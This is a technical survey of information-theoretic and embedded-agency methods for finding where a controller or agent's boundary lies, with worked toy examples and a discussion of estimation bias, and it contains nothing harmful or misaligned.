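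The history has to go back far enough. If a technician looks at W and sets the memory to match before the sensor is switched on, the memory and W are correlated from the start, and conditioning on the sensor's readings will not remove the correlation.

Causal blankets, proposed by Rosas and colleagues, condense a system's history into what matters for prediction. An analyst first divides the system into a controller and a controlled system and records both over time. The active part of the blanket is the smallest summary of the controller's past that, combined with the controlled system's own past, predicts the controlled system's next state as well as the two full pasts would. The sensory part is the corresponding summary of the controlled system's past, used to predict the controller's next state. The analyst builds each summary by grouping together all pasts that lead to the same predictions.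 Unlike the blankets of the free energy principle, this construction requires neither a steady state nor a system whose future depends only on its present.

Rosas and colleagues prove that every two-part system has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabeling. This determines what passes between the two parts but not how to divide the system. Ten variables can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and each split has its own causal blanket.

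One quantity in the theory might help to choose between them. A causal blanket cannot account for any dependence between the next states of the two parts that remains after conditioning on both pasts:

I(next controller state; next system state | both pasts)

Rosas and colleagues propose this leftover as a measure of how poorly a split fits the description of an agent that senses and acts. It can detect a bad split, such as one that separates two variables with a common source of noise. But if every variable updates from the previous step with its own independent noise, the leftover is zero for every split. This is true of a chain of sensors that each copy their neighbor's previous value, so the measure again cannot determine whether the controller begins at S1, S2 or S3.

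Unrecorded variables also limit what a causal blanket can show. If sunlight warms both a room and a nearby sensor and nobody records the sunlight, the sensor's past readings may help predict the room's temperature even though the sensor doesn't affect it. Rosas and colleagues say that in partly observed systems their construction shows which variables predict others, not what would happen if someone intervened.

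Once the boundary extends over time, control information has to be conditioned on the past of whatever receives the information. For what the controller learns in one step, this is

I(past of the controlled system; next controller state | past of the controller)

Information theorists call this transfer entropy. Rosas and colleagues prove that replacing the sender's full past with its part of the causal blanket leaves the value unchanged. In the remembered-reading example, the controller gains 0.53 bits from the first reading and 0.21 from the second, which add up to the 0.74 bits that the two readings together carry about W. Without conditioning, the second reading also carries 0.53 bits, and the total would be 1.06 bits, more than the one bit W contains.

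The analysis must also state what counts as the controller's past. Touchette and Lloyd condition on its past actions when they extend their bound to continuous time. If the controller stores the first reading without acting on it, there are no past actions to condition on, and all 0.74 bits count as new when it acts. If we condition on its memory instead, only 0.21 bits are new. An observer who cannot see inside the controller has to use its actions, and will therefore count some of the information as arriving later than it did.

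An observer may also be unable to infer all of the controller's information from its behavior. If the motor can only flip W or leave it alone, the second reading doesn't help, because the best guess from two readings is still wrong 10% of the time. The entropy of W falls by at most 0.53 bits, so an observer can certify at most 0.53 of the controller's 0.74 bits.

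## Agents that move: boundary proposals from embedded agency

The devices measured so far stay in place, so an analyst can label their sensors and motors once and keep the labels. But a grasshopper's eyes and legs move with it when it hops. Embedded agency is the study of agents that, like the grasshopper, are part of the world they act on.

### Why an embedded agent has no list of inputs and outputs

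*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces its subject with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only on a screen and affects only by pressing buttons, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. Her choice is part of that world, and nothing in it is marked as her input or output.

Most theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, the agent exchanges actions, observations and rewards with its environment through fixed channels. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that because AIXI is not computable, this fails when two such agents meet. Each is part of the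 other's environment, so neither agent's true environment is among those it considers, and the usual guarantees no longer apply.

Touchette and Lloyd's model suits Alexei too, since C and X are separate variables from the start. For Emmy, someone has to find C first, which is harder if the world contains copies of her. Demski and Garrabrant write that if two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, whether one of them controls both robots' actions or only her own depends on how she draws the boundary around "yourself".

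This choice affects the measurements. Suppose two machines run the same program, each reading its own bit and flipping it if it is 1. The two bits start equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Both end at 0, so the entropy of the pair falls by 1 bit. If the controller includes both machines, the blind baseline is zero and an observer can certify 1 bit. If the controller includes only the first machine, the second is part of the dynamics and sets its own bit to 0 whatever the first does. The blind baseline is then 1 bit, and the observer can no longer certify any information, even though the first machine's action still carries 1 bit of information about the pair.

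Functional decision theory, a theory of how such copies should choose, groups all parts of the world that run the same function into one agent. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, remarks that this only moves the problem from physical space to the space of possible algorithms, where someone still has to decide which algorithms are the same.

The blind baseline also depends on what would happen in situations that never occur, which a full description of the world does not include. The thermostat never heats a warm room, so in a record of its behavior the combination "warm and on" has probability zero, and the probability of any result given that combination is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same difficulty for an agent that reasons about itself. If the agent knows it will take a five-dollar bill, it cannot use ordinary conditioning to calculate the expected value of taking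 ten dollars instead. An outside analyst can force the switch on in a warm room and see what happens, but must already know which part to force.

### The hopping grasshopper

In November 2023, Demski published an argument, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat, that Markov blankets, which make the variables on their two sides independent, cannot mark the edge of an agent that moves. The argument assumes a model whose variables describe what is in each small region of space at each time. An object that sits still or moves on a fixed course occupies a known set of these regions, but a grasshopper that may hop either way, depending on what it senses, does not. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* explains that a set of regions covering both possible hops includes empty air, while a set limited to those the grasshopper is certain to occupy leaves some of it out.

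Waiting to see which way the grasshopper hops doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone learns the values of its variables. Once all the values are known, no variable adds information about any other, so every set of variables is trivially a blanket.

A simple robot example shows how this affects control information. The robot stands on the middle of three squares, next to a lamp that is on or off with equal probability, and stores the lamp's state in its memory. A shadow then falls from the left or the right, again with equal probability, and the robot moves to the square on the opposite side. From there, it sends a radio signal that toggles the lamp if its memory says "on". The lamp always ends up off, so its entropy falls by 1 bit. The table compares four choices of controller after the robot has moved, with all figures in bits.

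| Controller | Information about the lamp | Information about lamp and shadow together | Blind baseline for the lamp | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left square | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | none |
| Right square | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | none |
| Both squares | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot's memory, wherever the robot is | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Half the time, the robot is on the right, turning off the lamp, and the left square is empty. If an analyst treats only the left square as the controller, leaving it empty counts as a blind action that always turns off the lamp. This raises the baseline to 1 bit and removes the certificate.

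Counting both squares as the controller restores the certificate, but the controller then includes an empty square. The number of extra squares grows quickly with the number of steps. If a robot on a large grid can stay put or move to one of four neighboring squares at each step, it could be on any of 20,201 squares after 100 steps. A fixed set that is sure to contain the robot has to include all of them, along with anything else on them.

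### Wentworth's reply and what it leaves open

John Wentworth replied that Demski's idea of a blanket was too narrow. Demski had considered only sets of variables that cut the model's graph in two, but a blanket can be any random variable that makes the two sides independent, including one computed from many others. The last row of the table gives a function of this kind. Demski later gave the example of an animal's skin temperature, which has a value wherever the animal goes.

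Demski accepted the reply, marked his post as no longer endorsed, and added to its title that the argument does not apply to non-causal blankets. He had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model of the world's small regions. The original argument still rules out blankets made of fixed regions.

Wentworth then objected to his own reply. If we don't know where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which function of the variables is its blanket, and if we knew the function, we would already have found the agent. He thought this objection was basically right. He still believed that agents' boundaries are blankets, but concluded that the simplest version of the idea lacks some piece needed for locating the agent. Demski disagreed, arguing that someone can know that skin temperature and similar quantities form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

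Both are partly right. The robot's memory is well defined even if we do not know which square the robot is on. But to compute it from the contents of the squares, we need a rule for identifying the robot on any square. That rule is easy to write for a toy robot, but for a grasshopper described atom by atom, it would have to include most of what we mean by "grasshopper".

We could instead search for the function. The two squares can be in four arrangements, and there are 15 ways to group these into the values of a function. Four of the 15 functions carry the full bit about the lamp, and the simplest is the robot's memory. So a search that starts from the lamp can find the memory without using the concept of a robot. A search that starts from the shadow finds the robot's position instead, which carries 1 bit about the shadow and none about the lamp. We therefore have to decide which part of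 the world the agent is supposed to know about, but we don't need to know where the agent is.

The number of candidates also grows very fast. With ten squares there are 20 arrangements and about 52 trillion functions. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) acknowledges that no fixed set of raw measurements can enclose a moving agent. It proposes looking for quantities that stay the same as the agent moves, while tolerating a small leak through the blanket. This narrows the search, but an analyst has to decide which changes count as mere movement and how large a leak to allow.

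Demski saw another drawback in Wentworth's reply. A blanket that is not built from a causal model may have no inputs or outputs. Control information doesn't need them, because it requires only a joint distribution, but the blind baseline also depends on what would happen if the controller's state were different. This is clear for the robot, because we can change the memory on whichever square the robot occupies. It is less clear for skin temperature, because warming the skin with a lamp and warming it with a fever have different effects.

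### Critch's directed blankets

Andrew Critch's definition, published a year before this exchange, already lets the boundary depend on the state of the world. He divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of a living system. The active boundary, A, consists of features that the inside mainly controls, and the passive boundary, P, consists of features that the environment mainly controls. Everything else is the environment, E. Each part is a function of the whole world state, and the four together fully determine it. Critch says that the parts do not have to be distinct regions of space, so the viscera can be the robot's memory, whichever square the robot is on.

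Two quantities measure how well such a boundary holds. A prime marks the next time step:

infiltration = I(V',A' ; E | V,A,P)

exfiltration = I(P',E' ; V | A,P,E)

Infiltration is information that gets from the environment into the viscera or the actions without first passing through the boundary. Exfiltration is information that gets out without first passing through it. Critch calls the boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket, approximate because small leaks are acceptable and directed because perception and action have separate channels. He combines the leaks at different times by taking their average or maximum.

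If we draw the boundary around the left square, 1.5 bits infiltrate when the robot moves, because the robot may come in from outside. If we instead treat the memory as the viscera, the robot's light sensor as the passive boundary, and its position and radio signal as the active boundary, infiltration is zero, because the memory stays the same and the sensor determines which way the robot goes. This is an improvement on fixed regions. We can use Critch's scores to show that a proposed boundary follows the robot correctly, but they don't produce the proposal.

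The scores also don't always distinguish between proposals. If each sensor in the three-sensor chain copies its neighbor's previous value, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero wherever the controller begins. The leftover dependence that Rosas and colleagues use to score a split was also zero for every split of this chain.

Critch also requires that the boundary and viscera make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. He describes these decisions by a rule that gives the probabilities of the next viscera and actions from the current viscera, actions and perceptions. The rule fits perfectly only if infiltration is zero. But such a rule can be very simple, so the formula does not exclude a stone whose only rule is to stay unchanged, as long as nothing breaks it.

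The condition matters more for Critch's account of crossings. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but Critch does not count this as a violation of Bailey's boundary if Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working and Bailey "decides" to open up. It would be a violation if Alex forced its way in and disabled the rule. The two cases differ in how the crossing comes about, which the number of bits that cross doesn't measure.

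Infiltration depends on what happens in the world as well as on how strong the boundary is, so it can also make a serious crossing look minor if the crossing is rare. If a technician overwrites the robot's memory with a random bit in one step out of ten, on average, infiltration is 0.29 bits per step. If the technician comes only once in a thousand steps, it is 0.006 bits, although each visit does just as much damage. If nobody ever comes, it is zero, even if the robot has no casing and anyone could reach in.

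In the comments below the post, Garrabrant objected to dividing the boundary into active and passive parts, because he thought some features would seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch suggested splitting the boundary into very fine features and assigning each to the side with more control over it. Garrabrant granted that this could make the division work by definition, but doubted that the resulting categories would be natural. He also preferred to regard the boundary as belonging to both the agent and the environment. In the sensor chain, the choice of side changed the control information.

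Once someone has specified the four parts, Critch's scheme supplies a C. It helps less with X and X', because E is everything outside the robot. The entropy of E changes for many reasons unrelated to the robot, so the analyst still has to single out the lamp. The environment affects the passive boundary after one step, the action after two and the environment again after three. If X is the lamp now, then C is the action two steps from now and X' is the lamp three steps from now. The robot may act in the meantime, so the calculation has to condition on its earlier actions. With these additions, we can compute both ΔH and I(X;C).

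### Garrabrant's Cartesian frames

Cartesian frames avoid the problem of movement by not treating the agent as a physical part of the world. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define one as a set of options for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a rule that gives the possible world that results from each combination. We can write a small one as a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns. The example in Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* concerns someone who may carry an umbrella:

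| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |

The same four worlds also fit a different table:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Suit the weather | Umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |
| Defy the weather | No umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |

The first agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, and the second chooses whether to be properly equipped. Garrabrant deliberately treats neither choice as more basic, though most people would call the first basic and the second a policy built from it. If the basic options are "suit" and "defy", then "always carry an umbrella" is the complicated policy, because the agent has to suit the weather when it rains and defy it when the sun shines.

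Control information differs between the two tables. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, and the person looks outside and always chooses correctly. Let X be the weather and X' be whether the person is properly equipped. Swapping a table's rows and columns makes the environment the agent, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the result the dual. The last row of the comparison uses the dual of the umbrella table, so in that row X is the umbrella, not the weather. All figures are in bits.

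| What C chooses | X | I(X;C) | ΔH | Blind baseline | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella or none | Weather | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suit or defy | Weather | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Rain or sun | Umbrella | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If someone always chooses "suit", the choice carries no information about the weather. Looking outside is now part of what "suit" does, just as copying became part of what "on" did in the sealed one-bit device. In the last row, the weather seems to control the outcome by using 1 bit of information about the umbrella. The numbers match those in the first row because mutual information is symmetric and the two choices jointly determine the outcome. We reject the last row because the person responds to the weather, but the table of worlds doesn't show which one responds to the other.

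A Cartesian frame has its own way to describe what an agent can see. The agent can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it has another that copies the first when it rains and the second when it doesn't. In slides also titled *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) writes out the table for an agent that knows the weather. Its four rows are always carry an umbrella, never carry one, suit the weather and defy the weather. Each row is a complete policy, chosen once. If C is the row, it carries no information about the weather, even though the agent sees the weather. To get 1 bit, we have to unpack the row into actions, and then choose whether to define an action by whether the agent carries an umbrella or by whether it suits or defies the weather.

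Garrabrant also proves that no agent can both observe and control the same property, as long as the environment has at least one possible state. A thermostat is consistent with this because it observes the temperature before it acts and controls the temperature afterward. The theorem therefore supports the separation of X and X' in Touchette and Lloyd's model.

A Cartesian frame can easily describe a grasshopper that hops, because its rows are options, not places. The grasshopper's options could be to hop toward a shadow or away from it. Garrabrant includes a case in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so all its options lead to the same world. In *boundaries vs frames*, he uses "boundary" for a division of objects into inside and outside, and "frame" for a division of the possible states into two independent factors. Every boundary corresponds to a frame, but some frames do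 not correspond to any boundary. This makes it possible to describe agents that move, but it also leaves more frames to choose from. Even the four umbrella worlds can fill a two-by-two table in six different ways, counting duals separately.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat two Cartesian frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. This makes sense for a theory of what agents can do, but entropy depends on duplicates. Suppose we split "rain" into morning rain and afternoon rain, which are equally likely and lead to the same outcomes. The entropy of the weather rises from 1 to 1.5 bits, and so does ΔH. The blind baseline rises from 0 to 1 bit, because carrying an umbrella gives the same outcome for both kinds of rain. The certificate therefore falls from 1 to 0.5 bits, while the umbrella decision still carries 1 bit.

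For a chosen split, a Cartesian frame gives the available actions and their results, which the blind baseline requires. Garrabrant deliberately leaves out the agent's actual behavior and the probabilities of the environment's states. Computing ΔH and I(X;C) requires both, along with a choice of which feature of the resulting world is X'.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) proposes doing without the split between controller and controlled system. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a smaller target set, even if something disturbs it along the way. His examples include a ball in a valley, a computer calculating the square root of two, and a crew building a house. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day.

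Flint thinks it often makes no sense to ask which part of such a system does the optimizing. A tree grows toward its full size and recovers from the loss of a branch, but it can't be divided into an engine that optimizes and an object being optimized. Someone working to earn money needs a liver, but asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

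This removes C, but the analyst still has to decide what to leave out of the description. Flint requires the system to be physically closed, and in a complete description of a closed system, different states never merge. A ball that comes to rest at the bottom of a valley has warmed the ground by friction, and the motion of the ground's atoms still reflects where the ball started. The target set is smaller than the basin only if we describe the ball's position and ignore those atoms. Likewise, the one-bit device qualifies as an optimizing system only if we describe X and ignore the register.

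Even then, the verdict depends on which disturbances we allow. If we flip X before the sensor acts, the device still sends X to 0. If we flip it after the sensor and before the actuator, X ends at 1. A thermostat withstands both kinds of disturbance to the room because it keeps measuring, but it does not withstand a cut wire. A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin cannot stop it from reaching the target. If so, choosing the disturbances amounts to choosing the size of the basin. The reviewer also pointed out that Flint's definition is close to the standard notion of an attractor, which Flint acknowledges.

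The choice of target is just as open. Flint says that billiard balls on a table are not an optimizing system, because nudging a moving ball changes where the balls end up. But he allows a target to include many states, such as all the full-grown shapes of a tree. If the target is "all balls at rest", and the description includes speeds, the billiard balls reach it from almost any start and after almost any nudge. *Defining optimization* discusses the extreme case, in which one names whatever a system ends up doing as its target. It doesn't treat this as a serious challenge, but says a good definition should deal with it. Flint's definition excludes some cases, since a single unrepeated outcome shows no tendency to return after a disturbance, but it doesn't exclude the billiard balls at rest.

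Flint's definition specifies X and X' well enough for us to compute ΔH once we choose the variables and the probabilities of the starting states. If a ball is equally likely to start at any of 16 positions in a valley and always ends at the bottom, ΔH is 4 bits. ΔH is still 4 bits if a robot stands by to push the ball over any obstacle, so we can't tell from the entropy reduction whether there is a controller. Without a C, I(X;C) is undefined. If we add a C whose only action is "let the system run", the blind baseline equals the largest reduction the system can achieve, so we can never certify any information.

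Flint offers two ways to look for a controller in systems that have one. A system is highly "dualistic" if it recovers when we disturb one part but fails after small damage to another, as when a robot can cope with a moved vase but not with a scrambled memory. The fragile part is a candidate for the controller. But this test also picks out every part that the controller needs to function. In the sensor chain, all three sensors, the wires and the power supply are equally fragile. In the example of someone earning money, the test would count the person's liver as part of the controller.

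A system passes the other test, retargetability, if a microscopic change can give it a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory can make it put the vase somewhere else, but no such change works for a ball in a valley. This test is more selective, but it does not find C. In a thermostat, it picks out the dial that sets the temperature. The dial stays at the same setting whatever the room's temperature, so the information about the room is in the switch, not the dial.

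## Methods that search for the boundary in data

Critch's leak scores apply only once someone has proposed a boundary. Other researchers try to find the boundary from data. Some change one part of a system and watch which other parts adapt. Others only record the system, score the possible boundaries and keep the one with the best score.

### Testing which parts adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent by this definition because it would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

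Their test pairs every variable with a mechanism, the rule that produces the variable from its direct causes. In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches its chosen side with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, p and q, respectively.

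A mouse that goes right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and one that goes left gets it 30% of the time, so a trained mouse goes right. If the experimenters lower q to 0.1 and run enough trials for the mouse to learn, the two percentages swap and the mouse goes left. The same happens if they restore q and lower p to 0.25. The decision rule therefore responds to both of the other mechanisms, p and q, neither of which responds to any other mechanism.

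Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm finds all such links. For each pair of items from the list of variables and mechanisms, it changes one, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the other changes. It then separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what is only a means. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to p because it no longer has a reason to care about the ice, so position is only a means. Nothing in the model depends on getting the cheese, so the algorithm treats the response to q as a sign that the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake. That response also disappears if the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, as it should if the mouse chooses a side in order to get the cheese.

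A second algorithm uses these results to label the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal, and it assigns decisions and goals linked in this way to the same agent. A third algorithm takes a diagram of decisions and goals and derives the responses it implies, so that a researcher can check a diagram drawn by hand.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds optimally to every change the experimenters make. They work through their examples by reasoning, without measured data. A full experimental check of ten variables and their mechanisms would involve 20 items, or 380 ordered pairs. Even if each item had only two settings, there would be 262,144 ways to fix the other 18 for each pair, so the worst case needs almost 100 million comparisons. Kenton and colleagues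 mention that more efficient procedures exist.

A controller can use information without adapting its policy. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by this test, although its switch carries 1 bit of information about the room. Designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

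Conversely, the mouse passes the test, but it always goes right, so its choice carries no information about where the cheese is in a given trial. If the experimenters set q to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability and let the mouse relearn each time, its choice carries 1 bit about the setting and 0.53 bits about the cheese. Whether the mouse uses information therefore depends on whether the measured interval includes its training.

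### Dropping and merging variables

Kenton and colleagues state that the labels "decision" and "goal" have meaning only relative to the variables in the model. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. If the model contains all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if it leaves out the reading.

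Each of these models still contains an agent, but a model that leaves out everything the decision affects would not. Suppose an analyst records only the direction the mouse chooses and a bell that starts each trial. The mouse learns exactly as before, but the algorithms find no decision, because the choice affects no other variable in the model. Merging the choice, the position and the cheese into one variable, "the trial succeeded", also removes the agent from the model, since a decision and its goal have to be separate variables.

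Merging variables can also change the number of agents. Some learning systems consist of an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. The algorithms find two agents in such a system, an actor whose goal is to pick the action with the highest estimate and a critic whose goal is to make accurate estimates. Kenton and colleagues also give a coarser model with fewer variables and a single agent, and consider both models accurate. The critic's estimates are an input to the controller in the finer model and are hidden inside the controller in the coarser one.

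They do regard it as a mistake that the algorithms merge a person and a robot with a shared goal into a single agent. This happens because the algorithms group decisions by their goals. An analyst who used this result as a boundary would credit the controller with everything that either the person or the robot knows.

### Scoring how well a system predicts itself

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, start from recordings alone. They want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find living individuals without knowing what life there looks like. In their view, an individual carries information from its own past into its future. Let S be a candidate system, E its environment and S' the system at the next time step. Their main quantities are

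A* = I(S';S)

nC = I(S';E|S)

A = I(S';S|E)

Autonomy, A*, is the information that the system's present state gives about its next state. Non-closure, nC, is the additional information that the environment gives about that next state. Another measure of autonomy, A, counts only the information from the system's present state that the environment does not also give. The difference A* − A is large when a system has information about its environment but receives little new information from it. Krakauer and colleagues call this non-trivial informational closure.

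These measures can be worked out for four simple systems, each a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All figures are in bits.

| System | A* | nC | A | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit that never changes and is unrelated to anything else | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bit that never changes and always equals a bit in the environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch that copies a room whose state is random at every step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
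| Bit that flips whenever a random bit in the environment is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The switch is the best sensor in the table but has no autonomy, while the unrelated bit, which could be a mark on a stone, has the maximum autonomy. This follows from the definitions, because non-closure is the transfer entropy from the environment to the system with one step of memory, and the analysis of causal blankets used transfer entropy to measure what a controller learns. A search for systems with high autonomy and low non-closure will therefore miss controllers that mostly react to new events.

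Krakauer and colleagues look for a boundary by adding variables to the system one at a time and stopping when autonomy no longer rises. They show that adding variables never lowers autonomy, so no part of the recorded world can have higher autonomy than the whole. The whole also has zero non-closure because nothing is left outside it. This stopping rule does not solve the problem, because adding the stone to any system raises its autonomy by 1 bit. Krakauer and colleagues expect that adding a second animal's limbs to the system would not improve prediction of the first animal. That may be true, but their formula also counts how well the added limbs predict their own future.

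*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes a stricter criterion for groups of species. A group must predict its own future better than any of its parts does, and any addition must make the prediction worse. Autonomy as defined above cannot meet the second condition because additions never lower it, so the criterion needs a score that penalizes larger groups.

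Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, the published version of the 2014 paper, distinguish organismal, colonial and driven forms of individuality, so even one set of recordings may support several boundaries. These forms are also easy to confuse. *Community First Theory* applies the measures to dividing cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. It classes 27% of the cells in the middle phase of the recordings as informationally closed because A* − A is close to zero, although their siblings still carry information about their future. By Krakauer and colleagues' formula, however, A* − A equals I(S';E), the information the siblings carry about a cell's future, minus the non-closure, nC. If the difference is zero and I(S';E) is positive, nC must also be positive, as it is for the switch in the table, so the cell is open to its siblings.

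### Labels that move with the object

A hopping grasshopper does not stay within any fixed set of places, so in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead let the labels change over time. They accept that a system has too many Markov blankets for the definition alone to pick one, so they prefer the labels that give the simplest description of how the whole system moves.

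The model has three groups of summary variables, for the environment, the boundary and the object. Each group's next state is a linear function of the present state plus noise, and the object and environment have no direct link. Every recorded element, such as a ball or a point on a fuse, has one of the three labels at each moment, and its measurements depend only on the summary variables for that label. An element cannot change from object to environment without first becoming part of the boundary. The algorithm alternately estimates the labels from the summary variables and the summary variables from the labels. Its score is a lower bound on the probability of the data under the model, and unnecessary complexity reduces the score.

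Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulated systems, including Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in from one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method with fixed labels always found one object, centered on the middle ball. The new algorithm usually labeled the moving balls as the object, the nearly still ones as the environment, and balls in the middle of a collision as the boundary. Its second most common labeling made the still balls the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other.

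Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the cradle in both ways, either as one pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls. The two answers have very different consequences for control information. In the first, the environment is whatever hangs nearly still, so a controller has little uncertainty about its position to remove, whereas in the second the environment swings. Neither answer identifies the controller, because the equations treat object and environment symmetrically.

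The second system was a burning fuse, with 200 simulated flames measured at 200 points. The best-scoring runs labeled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, even though the flame was always consuming new material. This is a good answer to the objection that a Markov blanket cannot follow a flame. Some lower-scoring runs labeled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead. The flame's position appeared mainly in the environment's summary variables, while the object's summary variables tracked the release of heat.

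The third system was a single point moving chaotically according to the Lorenz equations. Its path circles one region for a while and then crosses to another. The algorithm labeled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" in between. These labels reasonably describe phases of the motion, but they do not divide the system into parts, because the point has only one label at a time.

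The last was a cluster of simulated particles that formed something like a cell with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, two stages of the membrane and two stages of the nucleus. When the membrane grew appendages that resembled flagella, the algorithm gave it a new label. An analyst who followed one label through time would lose track of the membrane at that point.

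Beck and Ramstead judged these results by how well they matched human intuition. Each time, they trained the algorithm on the complete data, ran it at least ten times and showed the highest-scoring run. They say this version is unreliable for prediction, because it treats nonlinear effects as noise and its labels quickly become uncertain without new data. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) adds that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data support most strongly, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do.

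### Choosing the boundary with the most apparent control

Someone looking for a controller might choose the boundary at which control appears strongest. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, or 1,022 for ten variables. If each variable may belong to the controller, the controlled system or neither, ten variables have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible assignments, and 57,002 of them place at least one variable in the controller and at least one in the controlled system.

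Maximizing control information gives strange answers even if the analyst knows every probability exactly. In the chain of a world bit W and three noisy sensors, with the motor command recorded as a separate variable, the command always equals S3. These two share 1 bit, more than any other pair, so the strongest "control" of one variable by another is between a signal and its copy. Larger sets score even higher. For example, a controller made of S1 and S3 has 1.42 bits of information about the other three variables, because this boundary cuts every link in the chain.

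Maximizing entropy reduction favors anything that settles by itself, such as a ball in a valley. Maximizing certified information works better because it correctly selects W as the controlled system in the chain, but the value is the same wherever the controller begins. Calculating it also requires the blind baseline, which recordings alone do not provide.

Limited data make the problem worse. The usual estimate of mutual information counts how often each combination of states occurs and treats those frequencies as probabilities. It is never negative, so chance patterns between unrelated variables always push it up. The standard correction puts the average excess at about

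(k_X − 1)(k_C − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where k_X and k_C are the numbers of states and N is the number of independent samples. For two 16-state variables and 1,000 samples, this is 225/1,386, or roughly 0.16 bits.

The excess grows quickly with the number of variables. If the ten variables are independent fair coins and an analyst has 1,000 tosses of each, the true information is zero for every boundary, but the average estimates are as follows.

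| Coins on each side | Possible combinations | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.80 |

(The correction formula gives 0.69 bits for the last row, but its values are too low when there are about as many combinations as samples.) A search through all the boundaries will therefore almost certainly report that about half of the coins control the other half, with at least 0.8 bits of information.

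This can happen even when the data include a real controller. Suppose a world bit and a sensor that copies it with 10% errors replace two of the coins. These two variables share 0.53 bits. The search will correctly put them on opposite sides of the boundary, but it will also divide the eight remaining coins between the sides. With five variables on each side, the estimate then averages 1.16 bits, more than half of which is noise.

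### Held-out data, penalties and interventions

One safeguard is to choose the boundary with one part of the data and test it on another. Recomputing the same estimate on the new data removes only the bias from choosing the highest score. The estimate itself is still biased, so if the analyst tosses the ten coins another 1,000 times, an even split will again average 0.80 bits.

The analyst should instead use the held-out data to test predictions. The analyst uses the first part of the data to estimate the probability of each state of the controlled system given each state of the controller. The score is the number of bits these probabilities save when describing the second part, compared with using only the overall frequencies. If those frequencies are accurate, the average saving cannot exceed the true information. The average saving is negative for the coins because the supposed controller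 makes the predictions worse.

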